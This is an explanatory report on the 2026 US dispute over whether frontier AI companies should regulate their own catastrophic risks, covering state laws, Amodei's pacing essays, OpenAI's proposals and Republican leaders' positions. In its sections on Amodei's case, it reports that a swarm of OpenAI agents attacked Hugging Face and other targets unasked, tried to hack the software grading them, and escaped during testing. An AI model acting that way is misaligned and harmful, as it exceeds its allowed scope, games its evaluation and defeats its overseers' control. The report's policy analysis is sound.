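# The 2026 dispute over whether AI companies can regulate their own catastrophic risks

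## What is in dispute, and how it reached Congress in 2026

Through much of 2026, politicians and technology companies in the United States argued over whether AI companies or the government should set the safety rules for the most capable AI systems. On the weekend of 12–13 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking for more regulation of his own industry. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. On 15 September, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, told a press conference that the companies did not need the government to slow them down. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, as Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting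 guardrails* (2026).

Johnson and Amodei disagreed on whether anyone outside an AI company should be able to force it to slow down. Johnson had no objection to a company slowing down voluntarily, and Amodei took his first step without waiting for a law. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably to Amodei. Karpf himself belongs to a third camp, which doubts both that the industry should police itself and that Amodei should design the alternative. A company's position can be hard to infer from its conduct, because it can ask for a law, sign a voluntary pact and lobby over the wording of a bill within the same few months.

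### The terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The three main state statutes define the term using the same threshold of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

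The same statutes share a definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, if the harm comes about in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes many other concerns about AI, including lost jobs, biased hiring decisions, and a long run of small harms in which no single incident reaches the threshold.

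Self-regulation means that companies set, check and enforce their own safety rules, and no public body can compel them. Critics call it an honor code when it rests only on the companies' word. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it, though a company that misleads people can still be liable under general law. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Department of Justice, announces a suit in which the state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or a court can enforce.

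### From a promise to a licence

Several options fall between an honor code and a government licence, and much of the 2026 argument is about which to adopt.

The weakest is a bare promise, which is what Amodei made when he offered to host embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic could withdraw the offer with no penalty beyond damage to its reputation.

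A published safety framework is a company's promise that specifies which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards each one triggers. Outsiders can compare the text with the company's behavior, but the company can rewrite the text when it becomes inconvenient.

Under mandatory disclosure, state laws require a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but leave most of the contents to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that a government that writes detailed rules too early may lock in bad ones. So the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check it. The weakness is that a developer can comply by promising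 little and keeping to it. The report treats California's version as a first step, and argues that the state should build up its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The Illinois law requires an annual audit by someone outside the company. It tries to keep the auditor honest by barring either party from holding a financial interest in the other and by barring payment that depends on the findings. The auditor must also see unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the law. Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The audit covers only whether the developer complied with the statute, so finding out whether the model is safe requires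 separate tests of the model.

At the strict end, the government can stop a release. Amodei asked for this power in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic had supported transparency laws in 2025 because, he argued, the risks were then too vague for more precise rules, but he wrote that this was no longer so. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or deter deployment of a model with unacceptable risks. A licence goes a little further, because a company must wait for permission instead of being free to release its model unless officials object. Amodei compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, so it falls close to the boundary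 between a power to block and a licence.

### The rules that already exist

Three states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but in early December 2026 only California's main requirements were in force.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes its four main duties: certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers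 must also report some incidents that fall short of a catastrophe, such as a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size, at 0.2 percent of the lowest revenue at which a developer counts as large.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can sue over retaliation themselves, but only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties. Connecticut has copied these whistleblower protections, and its ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026.

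New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires much the same framework and reports as California's law, but also requires registration with the state and allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An amendment in March 2026 cut them to a tenth of their original level, as Morrison Foerster explained in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the act, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

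Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, closely follows the other two laws but adds an annual audit. Its maximum penalties are the same as New York's. Most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not apply until 1 January 2028. The law also lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead, if Illinois designates that standard as substantially equivalent.

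The law firm Crowell, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), concluded that the three states had created "essentially a national framework" without federal action. That is a fair description of the laws' content, since a developer that meets one law will meet most of the requirements of the others. But the framework is not yet fully in force, and it depends on Congress not using preemption, its power to override state laws on the same subject.

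The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than any of these. It sets duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate and adversarially test these models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. American companies that sell in Europe are already subject to these powers, which apply only to the European market.

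Nothing comparable exists in American federal law. No federal statute obliges frontier developers to assess or reduce catastrophic risk. An executive order came nearest. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, to make companies report large training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. (Its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations lives on in the state laws.)

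Trump's own orders place no such duty on developers. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Wilson Sonsini wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no federal challenge to the California or New York laws, and it thought Illinois's audit requirement was more vulnerable to one. Trump's June 2026 order addresses the dangers of frontier models and gives several departments a more active role, but Latham & Watkins describes its review of new models as voluntary.

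Trump says the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Ordinary federal laws, such as those against fraud and computer intrusion, do apply to them, but these laws are mostly enforced after the damage is done and do not specify what a developer should test before release.

### How the dispute reached Congress

Members of Congress had introduced AI safety bills well before September 2026, but few treated them as urgent until that month. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for action, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*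 (2026). Their proposals ranged from a special committee to an outright ban on superintelligence. But one senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

Amodei's essay appeared on a weekend when the House had four days of session left before the November elections. The only related bill Johnson had scheduled dealt with data centers. Because the public quarrel between the companies and the Republican leadership began when Congress had almost no time to pass anything, its failure to act that month is weak evidence of what it would have done with a full calendar.

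The main events, from the first voluntary commitments to the elections, were these:

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed the order that made developers report large training runs.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies promised, at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models.
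- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of the later SB 53.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revoked Biden's order.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI safety.
- 11 December 2025: Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws.
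- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed the order that set up voluntary federal review of new frontier models.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 and said that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar, Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).
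- 2 August 2026: The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models began.
- August 2026: California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).
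- 8 September 2026: Coxon published his warning.
- 13 September 2026: With Amodei's essay just out, Johnson said that Congress should not rush into an "emergency moratorium", as Phifer reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026).
- 15 September 2026: Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact, hours after Johnson had said of AI guardrails "I hope it's voluntary", in an interview that Stan (2026) covered in *'I hope it's voluntary'*.
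- 3 November 2026: Americans voted in the midterm elections, with no federal law on frontier AI safety in place.

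## The developers' case for binding rules

Amodei made the fullest case for binding rules from inside the industry in three essays published in June, September and November 2026. He asked for more each time. In June he wanted the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model, and by November to stop a company from training one.

### Why Anthropic moved beyond disclosure

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, begins with reasons not to regulate too early. Regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. The effects of a new technology are also hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, or might itself turn on people.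 But the form of these dangers was still unclear, so a detailed law could have produced a lot of paperwork and missed the dangers that mattered.

Anthropic had run into trouble with rigid rules in its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei wrote that if the company sets itself such requirements for future models, ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than a legislature can revise a statute. So in 2025 Anthropic backed disclosure laws, hoping the evidence they produced would let lawmakers aim later rules more precisely. Amodei also gave a political reason. Most policymakers then saw AI as something like the latest consumer app, and disclosure "felt like all that was possible".

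By June 2026 he thought both conditions had changed. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks that could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. Policymakers had also become unusually open to acting, partly because of a public backlash against unregulated AI. But he thought their first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

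Anthropic published a legislative proposal, its Advanced AI Framework, with the essay. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) summarized it as a call for President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory. The core of the framework is the plan for third-party tests and a government power to block models. Amodei wanted to limit that power to the four dangers the tests cover, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. A government agency could do the testing, or the government could authorize and inspect private organizations that do it, an arrangement he calls "regulatory markets". Developers would also have to report safety incidents promptly and protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy.

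Amodei modeled his proposal on aviation because airplanes, like cars and drugs, are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or used badly. He expected the comparison to stop fitting, perhaps soon. If the most powerful AI systems came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, he wrote, governments might need harsher measures than he was proposing.

### Pacing and the embedded evaluator

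The June proposal focused on the release of a finished model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons why that was no longer enough. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He wrote that this had made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

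The second was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and other targets. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets had nothing to do with the agents' task. The agents also tried to hack the software that graded their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The agents escaped during testing, so a power to block releases would not have prevented the attack.

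His answer was pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The word came from an open letter in July by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers. They argued that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it.

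Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because he did not know what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for dangerous behavior would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show such behavior, and researchers can learn from it. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

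Pacing also works differently from a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likens it to "flattening the curve," with a society moving faster when it is comfortable with its security and slowing down when going any faster would overwhelm its institutions. He prefers this to halting progress and having to resume later from a worse position. But less than two weeks before Amodei's November essay, he warned that nobody had worked out what pacing would mean in practice, and that policymakers would turn to a flawed version if nobody did.

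Amodei's September plan had three steps, which he thought could overlap:

- Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
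- The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The evaluators come first because the other two steps depend on them. A promise to slow down concerns work inside a company, on models that outsiders may not know exist. Amodei's precedent was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator invited by a company has no such backing. That objection weakens the voluntary version of Amodei's plan but supports his request that governments make the arrangement compulsory.

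### Five principles for legislation

Two and a half months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for a federal law with five principles. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. (The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress is a separate document.)

The first principle is risk assessment. Some laws already require it for models that a company sells. Amodei would require a new assessment each time a developer starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. According to Parekh (2026), in the two-part newsletter commentary *AI*, internal models are included because they can go wrong or be stolen as easily as released ones. Developers would disclose serious incidents but share sensitive details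 only with regulators or independent evaluators.

The second is testing and auditing. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could then block a release, as in the June proposal, and also a training run inside the company. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials could not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

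The third proposal would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement. Unlike auditors and testers, who examine specific things at intervals, evaluators with continuing access can check whether a safety practice works day to day as the company has described it.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After a developer trains a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, it would have to wait before using that model to improve the next. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), although Anthropic's own voluntary wait is only 14 days. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four models a year, however quickly the company trains them. A 60-day wait allows about six, and a 14-day wait allows 26. A 14-day wait would therefore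 do little to slow a company until it was producing new generations within weeks.

Even a long wait would slow the chain without stopping research, because staff could keep using the previous model. The rule also depends on how "significantly more capable" is defined. A developer could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each too minor to count. Because the restricted activity happens entirely inside the company, a regulator would probably need embedded evaluators to know whether the company was complying.

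The fifth principle, pacing the frontier, sets conditions on capability itself. In September Amodei considered having the government either limit the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. By November he preferred the thresholds, with a qualified agency in charge. Parekh's explanation is that a cap on computing slows every company regardless of how careful it is, while a threshold rewards a company for making its models safer. Thresholds are harder to administer, however. Officials can count computing operations, but to apply a threshold they must measure how capable a model is and then judge whether its safeguards are good enough for that level.

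Parekh calls the power to block training, combined with the thresholds, "something close to a license to train". An agency could stop a model's training because its capabilities had outgrown its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. That goes well beyond the June proposal, which let a company train any model and gave the government power only once the company wanted to deploy it.

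Amodei added two conditions. First, he wanted a federal statute to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could still pass stricter laws on most subjects (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He had publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to preempt state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. Second, companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every rule. In his view, liability alone cannot ensure safety, so the country needs both liability and binding rules.

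### The argument step by step

The three essays together make an argument with five steps.

1. The risks are now concrete enough to regulate. The evidence for this is strongest for cyberattack and for misbehavior by AI agents, because both have already happened. There is also a measurement of the speed-up that worries Amodei: in November the evaluation nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reported. The catastrophes themselves are forecasts. In June Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. His warning about a botnet covers a period that runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can yet check it. He also accepts that AI cannot at present build its successors without human help.

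2. Commercial rivalry punishes a careful company. Amodei's evidence is the narrow gap between competitors. When he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, he called this "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also at most about an eighth of the year or two that he wanted to gain, which suggests how little a company feels able to give up alone. But he also described a force that pushes the other way, which he calls the "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few have done so those companies become much more interested in the practice. He considers this effect very strong. The stronger it is, the less the industry needs a law, so this step depends on how the two forces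 balance, and his anecdotes about hiring cannot settle that.

3. Outsiders cannot verify a company's promises. This needs no forecast. A developer decides what to train and how to use it internally, and it controls who sees the records. Inside access helps, as the METR finding shows: METR published it the month after Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment of its models and safety practices. However, Anthropic chose to grant that access, and the companies with most to hide have least reason to do the same.

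4. Some forms of coordination need legal permission. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce, and a pact to delay new models could look like one. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would require government support. This is a claim about how courts and officials would read the law, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dispute it. They call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks that the companies could use until Washington provides real leadership. If they are right, the companies could start coordinating now. That would remove one reason for a new law, though a company could still walk away from whatever they agreed.

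5. So the state must bind every developer. This follows from the earlier steps only if the state would do the job well. Amodei's reasons for caution in 2024, that regulators lack information and that rigid requirements miss the real risks, still apply to an agency that must decide which training runs to allow. His answer was to limit the agency's powers and to require a fair process. He wrote in June that AI would soon be too powerful for people to entrust it fully to either governments or companies, and that each needs checks. He gave much less evidence that an agency could keep up with the technology.

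The argument also depends on the premise that careful development can make the risks very small. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, it would stop. Mowshowitz, who agrees with him on preemption and liability, objects that Amodei asserts this premise without arguing for it, and calls the safety standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, the five principles are too weak, whereas those who want companies to regulate themselves complain that they are too strict.

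### Where the companies agree and differ

Parekh writes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft joined Altman and Musk in agreeing with the September essay within hours. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile commentary that portrays the essay as a way to protect Anthropic from competition, reports the same of Hassabis, Altman and Musk, but not of Nadella. Their agreement shows that slowing down had wide appeal among the industry's leaders, but not that they wanted a law, since the only step Amodei took at once was voluntary and his plan could mean different things to different companies.

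In his reply, Altman emphasized keeping people in control. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping. He also warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands. Any rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow could have that effect.

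On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay on pacing, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their two proposed principles are that these limits should be "evolving" and that developers should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they pass each new capability threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Altman and Brockman want the AI companies to agree on the limits among themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

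They suggested using perplexity to measure progress towards the thresholds. Perplexity, in its usual sense, measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing the next word from 10 equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. This gives a single number that is hard to dispute, and Amodei credited OpenAI for the idea. But a general score does not show whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a bank, so a regulator would still need separate tests for each danger. Downes objects to the whole proposal, which he considers a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, presumably because a limit that evolves can rise as fast as the models improve.

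OpenAI's second principle is very close to Amodei's fifth, since both would make further progress depend on safeguards. Parekh points out that they differ in who enforces this condition. Amodei wants Congress to act and an agency to have the power to stop a training run, while the OpenAI essay does not specify a government role, a waiting period or a means of enforcement. OpenAI has separately supported the Senate Commerce Committee's talks on AI, so these omissions do not mean that it opposes legislation.

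OpenAI's position on licences has also changed. In May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency to license the most capable systems. Two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before releases would be "disastrous". Anthropic has moved in the other direction. It had mixed views on California's SB 1047 in 2024, and has since asked for the government to be able to block models before they are built.

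The other companies' record on actual laws is older and more varied. In 2023 Microsoft proposed a licensing system for highly capable models, run by a new agency. Musk said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed all of the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign and argued that the code went far beyond the Act.

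These choices show that Musk has supported rules on catastrophic risk more readily than other kinds of AI regulation, and that Meta has been the most resistant of the group. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is also missing from Parekh's list of those who welcomed the September essay, although his absence is weaker evidence than a refusal would be. The choices do not show what each company would accept in 2026, when the models are far more capable and the proposals much stricter.

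Anthropic and OpenAI both want outsiders to test their models, but they disagree over whether the law should require it. They disagree most over the power to block a model. Both accept that safeguards should come before further progress, but only Amodei has named a number of days. Google's position on pace is less clear. Hassabis welcomed the September essay, but Constantin reported that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. The next day, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

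The clearest dissent came from Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most of these models run on. He rejected the September essay, and he and Amodei have disagreed all year about selling chips to China and about open-source AI. Nvidia has a direct stake in how any law defines pacing. Parekh notes that a cap on computing power would reduce demand for its chips, while capability thresholds would not directly reduce it.

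## The Republican leaders' case for self-regulation

Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips. The Republican leaders of Congress and the White House gave other reasons for leaving safety to the companies, and their reasons differed. President Trump doubted that the danger was real, and Johnson feared losing to China. Several senators expected to pass a law eventually, but wanted industry to act first or Congress to move slowly. Some of these reasons are objections to any binding rule, while others apply only to particular rules.

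### How the administration came to favor voluntary measures

Trump's AI policy began as a race with China. On 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's order, he told senior officials to end all of the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models. That July the White House published *Winning the Race*, its action plan for AI. The White House then believed that leaving commercial AI alone was the surest way to win, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The White House (2026) later proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, under which Congress would create no new regulatory bodies and would preempt state laws.

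The approach shifted in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model caused concern in Washington. Trump's order of 2 June lets companies submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. This closely resembles the mandatory arrangement he had abolished, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). So the administration had accepted that officials should see powerful models early, but it still would not require companies to share them. On 4 August it called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to the White House to clear up confusion about how it would treat frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the result.

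By September, then, the government was already dealing with the companies through private meetings and voluntary reviews. Its leaders objected to compulsion.

### What the leaders argued

At his press conference on 15 September, Johnson also said that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Roll Call quoted him as saying that if Congress imposed a moratorium, "we will lose our edge to China." Some members of Congress had just called for a ban on superintelligence, so he was answering a real proposal, though not Amodei's. Requiring a company to admit an auditor or report an accident takes little time away from research, so the fear of falling behind China is a weak reason to oppose such a rule. It is a much better reason to oppose a power to stop training runs, provided that the American lead is small enough for a delay to matter.

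Johnson could have strengthened his argument by noting that a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again on the day it learns that a Chinese competitor has caught up. Under a statute, it would have to wait for an agency or Congress to release it, and Congress is slow. But a company free to speed up can also do so for worse reasons, such as an American competitor's product launch.

Two weeks later, after lunch at the White House with Trump and the technology executives, Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but committed to no bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report from the House's AI task force, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.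 The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), described Johnson as having largely deferred to the White House, so his position may owe as much to party discipline as to any theory of regulation. Senator Rick Scott of Florida was blunter about Congress, though his argument gives no reason to trust the companies. He told the AP that Congress had not balanced a budget or secured elections, and asked why anyone would expect it to "get AI done."

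Trump went further than Johnson. He called the alarm a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy," and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Yet he also relied on the government's existing powers over the companies, which would hardly matter if the danger were a hoax. His more serious claim was that prosecutors can handle the harm AI may do. On 29 September he said that if people used frontier models for harm, "we are going to nab them," and he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do so.

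Of those three, the CIA has no law-enforcement powers inside the United States. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the federal agency most likely to act on a broken safety promise because it pursues companies for deceiving consumers. Prosecution is also better suited to a criminal who misuses a model than to a company whose agents attack a stranger without being asked, as OpenAI's did.

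Trump's remark about a strong president is hard to reconcile with self-regulation in the strict sense. It implies that the president may step in whenever he sees fit, and companies would have no published rules from which to predict his objections. Amodei had proposed a defined process partly to prevent such discretion.

When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, had asked on the Senate floor that day whether companies approaching the largest stock offerings in history would restrain themselves at the expense of their share price. His question did not depend on the character of any individual executive or board. Good character is some protection against recklessness, but it does not remove the pressure Schatz described, and executives who have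 it can be replaced.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, and he gave Trump the credit (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is reasonable to hold that whoever builds a product and profits from it should be responsible for making it safe, and a company with a federal certificate may become less careful, or blame the regulator after an accident. But responsibility usually also means answering to someone, and under the pact Sacks praised, the companies answer to committees of their own boards.

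Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, rejected Trump's "hoax" framing. He wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself and what should happen to companies that break the rules, some of which he said Congress could then write into law. Unlike an honor code, his approach would include consequences for violators. On 29 September he suggested "some sort of a certification," possibly modeled on the international standards for quality management. Under those standards, an outside body inspects a company and certifies that it has suitable procedures and follows them. Customers can refuse to buy from a company without the certificate. A certified company can still make a bad product, because the inspectors assess its procedures rather than its products.

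American finance already has a private self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. In July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that the AI industry and the administration might soon converge on a similar body for frontier AI, and that its success would depend on design choices already being made. One such choice is whether companies may decline to join. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires nearly all of those who deal with the public to belong to it, and because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. If AI companies could leave their version at will, its fines would be hard to collect.

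Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and John Thune of South Dakota, the majority leader, were drafting a bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, so they were not defending permanent self-regulation. Thune thought the bill was the "right approach" but was unsure it would gain support. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner." On 29 September he blocked a Democratic bill, partly because he thought it gave too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges."

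Cruz's distrust of agencies makes Johnson's complaint about obsolescence harder to resolve. Congress usually handles fast-changing technology by legislating a general duty and letting an agency update the details. A lawmaker who thinks that detailed statutes date too quickly and that agencies with broad powers are dangerous has few options besides courts and industry standards. If no federal bill reaches a vote, companies remain as free as if Congress had endorsed self-regulation, except where states regulate them. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said in mid-September that he saw no proposal close to a vote.

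Not all Republicans agreed. On the day of the White House meeting, Josh Hawley of Missouri called for mandatory tests of frontier models before deployment, citing national security.

### The arguments of scholars and think tanks

Outside politics, some writers have made the case for restraint more carefully. Few of them arrive at the policy that Johnson and Trump wanted.

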